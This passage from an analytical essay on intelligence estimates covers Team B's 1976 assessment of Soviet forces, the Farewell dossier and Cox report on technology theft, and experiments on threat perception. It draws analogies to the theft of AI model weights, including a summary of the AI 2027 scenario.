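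The panel also explained away most of the evidence against its view. It argued that Soviet leaders had been cautious in past crises because they were weaker then, and that they told Westerners nobody could win a nuclear war in order to influence foreign opinion. It saw their participation in arms talks as a way to compete more effectively. Any of these explanations might have been correct, but by accepting all of them the panel left itself few ways to discover that it was wrong.

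By its own account, the panel considered American forces only to give perspective on certain Soviet programs. That made it hard to judge whether the Soviets were arming from ambition or from fear, because a program that looks excessive in isolation may look different when compared with the opposing forces. The panel did consider fear as a motive but dismissed it, mainly on the historical grounds that Russia had probably invaded its neighbors more often than they had invaded Russia. Its analysis therefore made almost no use of the spiral model, in which each side's defenses alarm the other.

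### The submarine detector nobody had found

The panel's treatment of anti-submarine warfare shows how it handled missing evidence. American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack. Navies normally find submarines by sound, and the Soviets were behind in that technology. They were also researching non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or wake. According to the official estimate, they had little chance of becoming able to find and follow American submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

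Team B first claimed that neutralizing these submarines was among the highest Soviet priorities. It noted that the Soviets had made a major commitment to non-acoustic research in the mid-1960s and had since spent more. Given that effort, it found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" hard to understand. The report then suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and might deploy more in the next few years.

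The failure to find a Soviet detector should have made the panel less confident that one existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviets have a working detector, and a 40% chance that American intelligence would have noticed it if they did. When nobody notices one, the probability that it exists falls to about 20%. With poorer intelligence the probability would fall less, but it would not rise. During the missile gap, analysts had argued that a failure to find missile bases did not prove there were none. Team B went further and treated the failure to find a detector as something that a hidden one could explain, although a simpler explanation was that the research had not worked.

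The panel was right that a firm ten-year forecast was overconfident, because the agencies admitted they knew little about this research. The panel also asked for a review by neutral scientists, since the Navy tightly controlled much of the evidence and the panel had written its own assessment without the intelligence gathered since 1974. The Soviets later fitted wake sensors to some attack submarines, but no known Soviet system could track American missile submarines across the oceans, and the official forecast held up.

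### What became of the predictions

Team B's most precise forecast was that Soviet factories would produce perhaps 500 Backfires, a new medium-range bomber, by early 1984. The Soviets had just over 20 in service at two bases in 1976, and they had about 235 in 1984. Reaching 500 would have required building more than 60 a year. The Soviets built about 30 a year, the limit Leonid Brezhnev promised President Carter in 1979 that they would observe.

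Team B also thought the Backfire might have been designed to attack the United States as well as Europe and China. It listed the evidence against this fairly: the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, seldom practiced refueling, flew short missions and kept the bombers at unsuitable bases. But it noted that the Backfire could reach America by refueling in flight, and said the bomber's real purpose might not become clear until there were more of them. The Soviets used the Backfire for missions nearer home, as the CIA had expected. Garthoff sees Team B's view as another kind of mirror-imaging, because Americans tended to judge Soviet weapons by whether they could reach America. He traces the underestimates of Soviet medium-range bombers and missiles in the 1950s to the same habit.

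The panel was right that the Soviet Union planned to build the SS-20, a mobile missile for targets in Europe and Asia, in large numbers. It also feared that the Soviets could quickly convert SS-20s into ICBMs by adding a third stage, but they are not known to have done so.

The forecasts about missile accuracy mattered more, because only accurate warheads could destroy American ICBMs in their silos. The separate technical panel thought the agencies had underestimated Soviet accuracy, and the objectives panel repeated the criticism. In 1985, however, the CIA lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the main Soviet ICBMs. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) uses Soviet records to argue that the missiles of the 1970s were less accurate than Americans had believed. Podvig adds that even a theoretical ability to destroy the silos would probably have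 brought Moscow little political gain, because the outcome of an attack was too uncertain and the United States had many other weapons.

The panel had a better case on defense spending. The CIA had long put it at 6 to 8% of Soviet national output, and in 1976 roughly doubled the figure, partly because of a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970. Team B took this as proof that the military came first and that the economy put no real limit on strategic forces. But the figure rose because the weapons the CIA already knew about cost the Soviets about twice as much as it had thought. Soviet leaders were therefore willing to bear a heavy burden, as the panel said, but their industry was also less efficient than the CIA had assumed.

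That burden turned out to matter. In 1983 the CIA concluded that military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites Mark Kramer's finding that Politburo records from as early as 1980 are full of worry about the Soviet Union's relative power. Team B had expected Soviet confidence to be growing at about that time. Its defenders can point to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as the kind of boldness it had predicted, although a government can also use force because it fears losing ground.

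### The argument over Team B

Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, concluded in her history of the episode, *Killing Détente* (1998), that opponents of better relations with Moscow had used the exercise to discredit the CIA, and that the panel's claims about Soviet weapons were largely wrong. Garthoff similarly found that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate had proved mistaken, and that its corrections on specific points always made the threat look larger. In *Team B* (2004), Robert Farley describes the panel's method as "inferring capabilities from intentions." That description fits the submarine case well, but with missiles and civil defense the panel also inferred intentions from weapons.

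The Senate committee thought an outside review was legitimate and the technical panels were useful, but it objected that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome of the panel on objectives. Senator Gary Hart called the whole exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He also pointed out that the agencies already had a way to record dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA did.

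Wallop replied that the committee had examined only procedure and refused to say who was right about the Soviet Union, although the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. He wrote that for ten years the agencies had denied that the Soviets would do things they then did. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose skeptics, just as a similar review in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. He proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events. The estimates of the 1960s did badly by that standard, as did most of Team B's forecasts.

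Pipes defended the panel ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* and linked it to the American turn away from mutual assured destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the panel with exposing faults such as mirror-imaging, and says some of them persist in American intelligence.

Later interviews with former Soviet officials support part of the panel's case about doctrine. In the early 1990s, John Hines and colleagues questioned senior officers and weapons designers for a Pentagon study. They learned that the General Staff had prepared to fight a nuclear war and to strike first if it saw an attack coming. But they concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the leaders were deterred. One general recalled a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles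 with dummy warheads. Brezhnev was visibly shaken and kept asking whether it was safe. Team B had read the military manuals fairly well, but it was wrong to assume that the political leaders shared the confidence expressed in them.

### Influence before 1981

The panel had little direct effect on policy at first. Jimmy Carter became president seven weeks after it reported, and he abolished the advisory board that had proposed the panel. He canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and signed the SALT II arms control treaty in 1979.

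Team B had more influence on public debate. Several members belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group founded in November 1976 that campaigned for higher military spending and against SALT II. Moynihan wrote in February 1978 that the panel's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy." Carter later approved the large MX missile, and in 1980 he signed a directive on nuclear targeting that took more account of what Soviet leaders valued. But by then officials could see the new Soviet missiles for themselves, and the invasion of Afghanistan had changed the politics of defense. The panel probably helped prepare public opinion for these decisions, but it is hard to show that any of them depended on it. Several members gained more direct power in 1981, when they joined Ronald Reagan's administration.

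### How governments judge intentions

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo asked more broadly what evidence leaders and intelligence services use to judge a rival's intentions. She studied archival records of British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and Reagan's second term. She checked whether the assessments were based on the rival's military capabilities, its military doctrine, or actions that involved sacrifice or risk, such as signing a binding treaty or sending troops abroad.

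Leaders and intelligence services used different evidence. Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal impressions, especially from private meetings, and to information that fitted what they already believed. Reagan's view of Soviet aims changed as he got to know Gorbachev. Carter's advisers watched the same Soviet actions in Africa and disagreed about what they meant. Intelligence services relied mainly on measurements of the rival's military forces, which they had the staff and equipment to make. *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, a chapter on the Carter years, finds that most of the National Intelligence Estimates dealt with Soviet strategic forces and military intentions, and that efforts to understand political intentions played no significant part.

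Three cases can't establish a general law, and two of them involve the same pair of countries. But the finding supports Team B's complaint that the agencies concentrated on hardware, and it suggests that the habit comes from how intelligence services work rather than from the opinions of a few analysts. It offers less support for the panel's remedy, because people who look beyond the hardware do not necessarily find better evidence. Neville Chamberlain, for example, met Hitler in person and still misjudged him.

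Analysts who infer intentions from capabilities can easily count the same evidence twice. In the 1960s, analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted a modest deterrent and forecast a modest force. Team B saw a large force, inferred a drive for superiority and then forecast still larger forces. Neither forecast was new evidence about Soviet intentions, because each followed from an assumption about them. An observer of a rival AI program might similarly take a jump in capability as a sign of a national sprint, forecast a huge research effort on that basis, and then cite the forecast as evidence of how serious the rival is. If the rival stole the model, the jump is not evidence of a sprint, because the rival did not need one to gain the capability.

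### Whether competing teams help

Team B's conclusion was weak evidence about the Soviet Union, because a panel chosen for its pessimism would probably have reached it whether or not it was true. Readers could learn more from Team B's specific criticisms, such as that the agencies' old forecasts had been wrong and that they were overconfident about submarines, because these could be checked. The technical panels had narrower questions and could argue with the agencies about measurements, which may be why the two sides worked together better. Even so, constructive debate did not guarantee a correct answer about missile accuracy.

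The exercise did make the agencies take the question of Soviet intentions more seriously. According to an internal CIA memorandum, interest in the results had created a demand for deeper analysis of Soviet objectives, which would probably need outside scholars. The Senate committee wanted outside reviews to continue, but with panels that represented a range of views. Wallop preferred separate teams that each made the best case the evidence allowed, because a mixed panel might drift back toward a cautious consensus. His plan would need a team on each side of the official view. In 1976 no panel represented people who thought the agencies were too alarmed, so the debate could push the estimate only toward greater alarm. It would also help if each team had to make dated forecasts and say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

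Adding teams will not help if they all leave out the same explanation. If one team argues that a rival's new AI model shows exceptional talent and the other that it shows a secret crash program, both may overlook theft. Someone would have to assign a third team to argue that the rival stole the model, and give that team access to the security records of the companies whose models might have been stolen.

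## Two later reassessments after theft came to light: the Farewell dossier and the Cox report

In 1981, the Farewell dossier, a set of documents from a KGB officer, showed that Soviet weapons designers relied on Western technology far more than most American officials had thought. In 1999, the Cox report, written by a committee of the House of Representatives, said that stolen American designs had helped China develop its newest nuclear warheads. Both disclosures changed how Americans explained a rival's progress, but the evidence for the Cox report's claim was much weaker.

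### What Washington believed before 1981

The Soviet government reorganized its technical spying in 1970. It created Directorate T, a KGB department for foreign science and technology, and gave the work abroad to a branch called Line X. In *Duping the Soviets*, an article for the CIA's journal, Weiss (1996) recalls how Line X exploited détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s. Americans knew or suspected that about a third of one 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation worked for intelligence. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

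American agencies had no orders to look for such spying and hardly any sources on it. Weiss, an economist on the White House staff, and a few colleagues suspected a master plan. The officials who set intelligence priorities told them that there was "no evidence" of one and that such a plan was "not usual Soviet practice." Weiss turned out to be right, so his account may make the doubters look more careless than they were.

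In 1977, Carter administration officials defended their decision not to build the B-1 bomber partly by pointing to Soviet progress on a "look-down/shoot-down" radar, which lets a fighter attack aircraft flying below it. *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S* (Weisskopf, 1985) reports that Soviet technicians were then adapting American documents to build that radar. The radar threatened the bomber regardless of its origin, but it was poor evidence of how fast Soviet engineers could work on their own.

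### What the documents showed

Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer, evaluated the material Directorate T collected. He photographed 4,000 documents for French intelligence, which called him Farewell. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and included the directorate's reports on its goals, successes and failures. Weiss concluded that the Soviet Union was basing much of its military and civilian research on the West's.

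The American government published many more details in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The paper is unsigned and does not credit Vetrov, but much of it probably came from his documents. Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at who had written it when he told a correspondent in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the graphics and style might look familiar.

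According to the paper, designers in twelve defense industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons development, compiled their requests into a list and assigned the items to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. It set aside about half a billion rubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for purchases. The ministries then reported what they had received and how much work it had saved.

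In the early 1980s, this material helped more than 5,000 military research projects a year, which was nearly all of them, but most of the help was modest. According to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, Western technology raised the technical level of 66% of the projects, shortened or eliminated stages of research in 27%, led to new projects in 5% of cases, and changed the direction of existing ones in 2% (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

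Some individual gains were large. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved them about five years of development. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the time the Soviets took to field advanced weapons had stayed about the same. They had used what they acquired to make their weapons more sophisticated and to start work on additional ones. An observer who looked only at how quickly new Soviet weapons appeared would therefore have missed much of the effect.

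About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified, and some came from public databases. But their intelligence services helped collect about 90% of what Moscow judged most significant, so counting documents understates the value of spying.

The estimates of Soviet success also need careful reading. Weiss wrote that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, while the 1985 figure was about one-third a year, including those met only in part. The two may be compatible, since collectors who filled a third of the outstanding requests each year would fill about 70% of a given list in three years. The savings are less certain, because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate them to look important. The American analysts still thought the totals were conservative.

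### Less respect for Soviet innovation, more fear of Soviet weapons

The discovery lowered American opinion of Soviet innovation, but it did not show that Soviet engineers were incompetent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credited the Soviets with a mature industrial base that could turn foreign designs into working weapons, and rated them equal to the West or slightly ahead in some tank and antitank missile technologies. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* reports that in aviation, too, some design bureaus copied Western subsystems extensively, although the country had a strong technology base of its own.

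American estimates of the military danger did not fall. Weinberger said the Soviets were advancing their programs by several years and that the West was subsidizing their buildup. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* describes a 1988 study in which the Pentagon warned that bought or stolen technology was helping the Soviets catch up rapidly in weapons quality.

How long the danger would last depended partly on whether the Soviets could keep using what they took. The 1985 paper predicted that copying computer chips would become harder as they grew more complex, and that the Soviet lag in microelectronics would widen. The prediction seems to have been right. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's former science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years.

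### The American response and the pipeline story

The CIA set up a center to study technology transfer, and the Pentagon looked for ways to tighten export controls. The CIA's deputy director went to Europe to brief allied governments. According to Weiss, these meetings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. In January 1983 Reagan signed a directive on relations with Moscow that stressed preventing the loss of technology.

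Vetrov's documents also showed what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply versions of those items that would pass inspection but fail later. Weiss thought this would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. He reports that altered chips reached Soviet military equipment, and that flawed plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

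No public document confirms the best-known story about this operation, that it blew up a Siberian gas pipeline. William Safire made the claim in a 2004 column carried by the Taipei Times (2004), and the former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed told a similar story in a memoir that year. A former KGB officer from the region denied it. In 1996, Weiss, whom Safire credits with the plan, mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but not an explosion, though secrecy might explain the omission.

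### The Cox report's case against China

The House created a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox in June 1998, mainly to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee turned to nuclear weapons only in mid-October and held hearings on them in November and December. John Spratt, a Democratic member, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the evidence on nuclear weapons was much thinner because of this late start. The committee finished its secret report in January 1999 and published a censored version in May.

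The Cox Committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads. The most advanced was the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Small warheads would help China replace missiles in fixed silos with mobile ones, which are harder to find. The committee said the thefts had saved China years of work and given it design information "on a par with our own."

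American analysts began to suspect theft when China tested smaller warheads between 1992 and 1996. In 1995 a person approached the CIA outside China and handed over a secret Chinese document with information on the W-88 and technical details of other American warheads. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but its analysts still believed that the document contained American design information. The encyclopedia entry *Cox Report* cites the scholar Hui Zhang, who wrote in 2025 that nobody had ever explained why China would hand over such a document. If the secrets were accurate, China had the information whatever the messenger's purpose, but the document would not show how China got it or whether its designers used it.

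The committee also argued that China could not have developed such warheads alone because it had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. This argument is weak because the American tests covered many designs and purposes, so their total doesn't show how many tests one design needs. China had also tested a hydrogen bomb by its sixth nuclear test, in 1967. Some Americans later made a similar argument about Chinese AI laboratories, saying they had too few chips.

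### The damage assessment and the Stanford critique

The Cox committee had asked the executive branch to assess the damage. Analysts from several intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories did the assessment, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it. CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment*, published in April 1999, gives the main findings. The analysts agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying. They thought the information had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by steering it toward promising designs. They also listed other sources, including conferences, publications, contact with foreign scientists, leaks to the press and China's own research, and concluded that "the relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

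The analysts found no sign that spying had yet modernized China's deployed missiles. China had been able for years to put several warheads on its largest missile without American secrets, but had chosen not to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds China Pilfered U.S. Nuclear Secrets* (1999), a senior official told reporters that nobody could say how much China had stolen, or whether it had obtained documents or only careless remarks from scientists. Officials thought China had probably adapted American information for its own designs instead of copying a warhead.

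The strongest academic criticism came in December from Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, published at Stanford University. They found a tension in the committee's picture of China as backward enough to need American secrets but advanced enough to pose an imminent threat. They also found factual errors, such as the committee's claim that no country had ever deployed a neutron bomb, when the United States had deployed three types.

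The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on warheads, asked what China had learned beyond public information. He doubted that this would let it field new designs without testing them, and China had signed a treaty banning tests in 1996. This objection is strong for later designs but weaker for warheads that China tested before it signed. The committee dated the W-88 theft to between 1984 and 1992, which would have left time for tests, and the Stanford scholars accepted that China might have tested something similar. They also acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be secret.

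### Why nobody could measure the share due to theft

To measure what theft contributed, investigators would have needed to know how far Chinese designers had got before they received the American information. The Cox Committee admitted that it did not know how capable those designers were, how much they had stolen or whether another country had helped them. Similarities between Chinese and American warheads would not settle the question, because designers who want a small, light weapon face the same physics and may reach similar solutions.

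Even perfect records would not give a single percentage for the theft's contribution, because sources of progress can replace or reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have needed 12 years to develop a warhead alone, 9 with foreign publications, 8 with stolen secrets and 7 with both. The stolen secrets save four years if counted before the publications, but only two if counted after. Since China could read the publications anyway, two years is the better measure of what the theft changed. The agencies in 1999 could not fill in any of these numbers except the actual date of a test.

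### The case of Wen Ho Lee

Investigators looking for the source of the W-88 leak listed people who had worked on the warhead and also traveled to China or met Chinese scientists. They came to focus on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. This method could find a spy only if the leak had come from the places they searched. Panofsky pointed out that secret warhead information was also available in many parts of the Defense Department and its contractors.

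Los Alamos dismissed Lee in March 1999. In December, prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, because he had copied weapons files onto an insecure computer system and portable tapes. They did not charge him with giving the W-88 design to China. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, until he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000 and the government dropped the rest. The judge released him and apologized for how the government had treated him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press about him.

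Lee had broken security rules, but the case did not show how China had obtained the W-88 information. The agencies had concluded from the Chinese document that there had been theft, so the case's failure did not rule it out.

### Comparing the two reassessments

The Farewell evidence was better than the Cox evidence because it came from inside the program that used the stolen material. Vetrov's job was to evaluate what the KGB collected, and his documents linked particular acquisitions to Soviet projects. The main document in the Cox case showed something that China knew, and Chinese intelligence had chosen to hand that document over. Vetrov was also suspected in 1985, when Mitterrand wrongly came to believe that he had been a CIA plant and dismissed the head of the French service that had run him.

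People on all sides had reasons to favor a particular conclusion. Weiss and other officials around Reagan wanted to put economic pressure on Moscow, and proof of massive theft strengthened the case for export controls. In 1999, President Clinton's critics in Congress accused his administration of responding too slowly to Chinese spying. The Congressional Research Service (2000) quotes Clinton as saying that China had "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years, partly because of American engagement with Beijing. The Stanford group included a scientist from the Livermore weapons laboratory, and its editor was a former director of the laboratory.

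The Cox committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously, but the vote may not show that the evidence had overcome these interests, since Johnston and colleagues report that Democratic leaders had decided not to make the report a political issue. Spratt later called the claim that China's design information was on a par with America's "a reach," according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). A group under the former senator Warren Rudman, which separately reviewed laboratory security, complained that people had turned "possible damage" into "probable disaster."

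In both cases, the discovery or claim of theft lowered Americans' opinion of what the rival could do alone and raised their fear of what it might do next. Officials had reacted similarly to Klaus Fuchs's arrest in 1950. This reaction is reasonable if the theft is still going on or has given the rival something it has not yet used, but less so if the observer already knows what the rival can do and the theft only explains how it got there. The Cox committee thought China's new mobile missile, the DF-31, might enter service as early as 2002, but the Pentagon did not report its deployment until 2006. The delay may have had nothing to do with the warhead, so it is weak evidence about the value of the stolen designs.

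### Studying only the thefts that someone found

These cases show that a government can benefit from large-scale theft for years while its rival has only scattered suspicions, but they cannot show how often this happens. Historians know about the Soviet program in such detail because Vetrov volunteered, and about the W-88 document because Chinese intelligence decided to deliver it.

The thefts that become known are also unlikely to be typical. A campaign involving hundreds of officers and thousands of requests has more people who might defect than a single intrusion. Suppose 50 of 100 thefts are crude and 50 are careful, and investigators discover 60% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones. They will know of 35 thefts, 30 of them crude. If careful thieves also tend to run better research programs, a historian who studies those 35 cases will underestimate how capable thieves usually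 are.

The same problem affects any attempt to measure how often observers are wrong. If an observer credits a rival's own scientists with a gain that came from theft, and nobody ever discovers the theft, the mistake is counted as a correct judgement. A false accusation of theft may also go uncorrected for a long time, because the accused government can rarely prove that it did the work itself without revealing its own secrets.

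## Experiments and exercises on judging a rival's build-up

An experimenter can set the facts in advance, ask people to judge them and compare their answers with the truth, which historians of secret programs can seldom do. Several experiments have tested parts of the problem of judging a rival's progress, including how people explain someone else's success and how they react when a rival is about to grow stronger.

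### Talent, trends and missing causes

The *fundamental attribution error* is the habit of explaining what people do by their character while neglecting their circumstances. In a typical experiment, participants hear someone argue for a political position and know the speaker was paid to do so. American participants still assume the speaker believes the argument. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) reviews such experiments for their bearing on American views of China. She reports that Western observers also tend to attribute achievement to intelligence or innate talent when effort or good connections might explain it. An observer with this habit would credit a rival laboratory's sudden progress to its researchers' talent.

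Abbe also describes a study in which participants predicted how events would develop. Americans and Europeans were more likely to extend the present trend in a straight line, while Chinese participants more often expected it to change. In the earlier forecasting example, the observer's forecast was too high because the observer extended the trend in a straight line.

These studies are about how people judge other people and everyday events, so they are only indirect evidence about how analysts judge a laboratory. They also do not show that Chinese analysts would be immune. Abbe cites a 2024 study that compared Americans and Chinese on twelve cognitive tasks and found very few differences.

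A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein comes closer to the problem of leaving theft off the list. The researchers gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. Some participants saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have moved the probability of those causes to "all other problems," raising it to about 47%, but they gave it 14%. Similarly, an analyst whose list of explanations for a jump in a rival's progress omits theft may feel that the list is nearly complete, even if it includes "other."

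### Seeing the rival's point of view

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published matching survey experiments in 2024 that tested the psychology of the security dilemma among the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of it in both countries, more strongly among the Chinese respondents. They also tested a remedy that scholars often recommend, considering the other side's point of view. This changed the policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of Quek's research, the exercise can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. Perhaps people who already think the rival is aggressive become more alarmed after thinking through what it wants.

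Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded respondents of things that scholars expect to reduce fear, such as trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and how each side's defenses alarm the other. The reminders did not easily lower respondents' sense of threat. But a reminder in a survey is a weak treatment, so this result doesn't show that years of trade or arms control would also fail.

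Perspective-taking may disappoint partly because people are bad at it. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, ran a survey experiment with 839 Americans. Half explained why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people gave or plausibly could have given, and compared the results with random guessing.

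Participants who also thought the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who did not were right less often than chance, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They seem to have tried but pictured the wrong kind of person. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help. By analogy, an American official who thinks American AI threatens nobody may misjudge why a rival felt it had to catch up, whether by a crash program or by theft. The participants were judging fellow Americans who had no reason to deceive them, so judging a secretive foreign government should be harder.

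Earlier beliefs also affect how people read a rival's concessions. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun report two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Signals of Iranian good faith mostly persuaded the people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. If an AI laboratory accused of theft opened its training records to inspectors, the observers who most needed convincing might be the least likely to change their minds.

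### Bargaining with a rival that is about to grow stronger

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested the commitment problem with real money. Two students divided a dollar in each round of a game. Player A proposed a split, and player B accepted or refused. A refusal cost each of them 20 cents and started a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in every remaining round. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in later rounds, so B's position was about to get worse. After each round, the computer decided at random whether the game continued, with a 30% chance of another round in a short version and a 70% chance in a long one. Each version was played by 36 students.

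In theory, B should refuse every first-round offer in the long version, because B will probably face a stronger A later and A cannot promise to stay generous. In the short version, A should offer 73 cents and B should accept. After some practice, the students refused 63% of first-round offers in the long version and 51% in the short one. A gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. When Tingley excluded the few offers below 50 cents, which nearly everyone refused, the figures were 61% and 45%, a gap less likely to arise by chance.

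The theory was therefore right about the direction of the effect but poor at predicting how often students would fight. It predicted no refusals in the short version, but students refused about half of the offers, partly because A offered only 63 cents on average, so some refusals were sensible replies to bad offers.

Both players knew exactly how much stronger A would become. Hidden theft would deprive B of that knowledge, and Tingley's formula shows why this could matter. In the long version, B should fight only if A's chance of winning will rise above about 45%. Suppose A has stolen an advantage that will raise its chance to 40%, but B sees the gain as a sign of faster progress and expects 70%. B would then refuse any offer and fight, although it would accept about 87 cents in the first round if it knew the true figure.

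Quek ran similar laboratory experiments in 2015. A coming shift in power sharply increased conflict, but adding private information made no significant difference. This result may not extend to hidden theft, which can also make an observer expect a larger shift than the one that is coming. The experiments did not test that kind of mistake.

In the theory of preventive war, the declining side is more fearful. *The Damocles Delusion* raises the possibility that leaders of rising states feel more fear. Drawing on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and American Cold War documents, it argues that a feeling of national power makes people rely more on gut feelings and earlier beliefs, which inflate threats. If so, a rival strengthened by theft and its observer might misjudge each other at the same time.

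### Officials, committees and analysts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who have never had to judge a foreign weapons program. In 2018, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment on current and former members of Israel's parliament. Costly signals, such as moving troops or making a public threat, changed how resolved the politicians thought another state was. How far the politicians believed the signals varied with their general views on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience.

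Kertzer later compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. This makes the surveys of ordinary people more useful, though findings about politicians may not apply to an intelligence analyst who has studied one country for twenty years.

Governments also judge rivals in committees. In a large experiment published in 2025, Carly Wayne and colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less after new information. Resolve, a rival's willingness to stand firm, is different from its ability or hostility. But if groups also hold on to their first impressions of ability or hostility, a committee that has attributed a jump in progress to a crash program may be slow to accept evidence of theft.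 In another set of three experiments, groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favor conflict, and more diverse groups did no better.

Intelligence agencies teach analysts formal methods to counter such biases. The best known is *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the possible explanations in a table, marks which evidence contradicts each one, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Because ACH requires analysts to list alternatives, it seems like a good way to keep them from overlooking theft.

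Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have been discouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work as they liked on a problem with a known answer. The analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias toward a favored explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a related 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts without the method were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaging them across analysts was much more effective, reducing the average error by 61%.

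Those analysts were given their hypotheses. In real work they would have to think of theft themselves, and neither ACH nor averaging can supply an explanation nobody in the group has proposed. ACH might still be worth using for listing hypotheses, a step these tests did not examine.

### War games and the AI 2027 scenario

War games and tabletop exercises put people in the role of decision-makers and let their choices shape events. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In 2024 its facilitators reported that, across 43 games, competition between the teams was often destabilizing, information security mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' impressions of games they designed themselves, so the finding about security may partly reflect rules that allow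 and reward theft.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a Chinese laboratory is falling behind because it has too few chips, and early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Officials soon conclude that a state was responsible.

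The American officials in the story know about the theft, so the jump in Chinese ability doesn't puzzle them. They know how good the stolen model is and that the Chinese laboratory still has fewer chips. They tighten the company's security by bringing in military and intelligence staff, and they authorize cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory. Knowing the cause corrects their view of Chinese ability but doesn't calm them, much as Washington's fears did not subside after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs.

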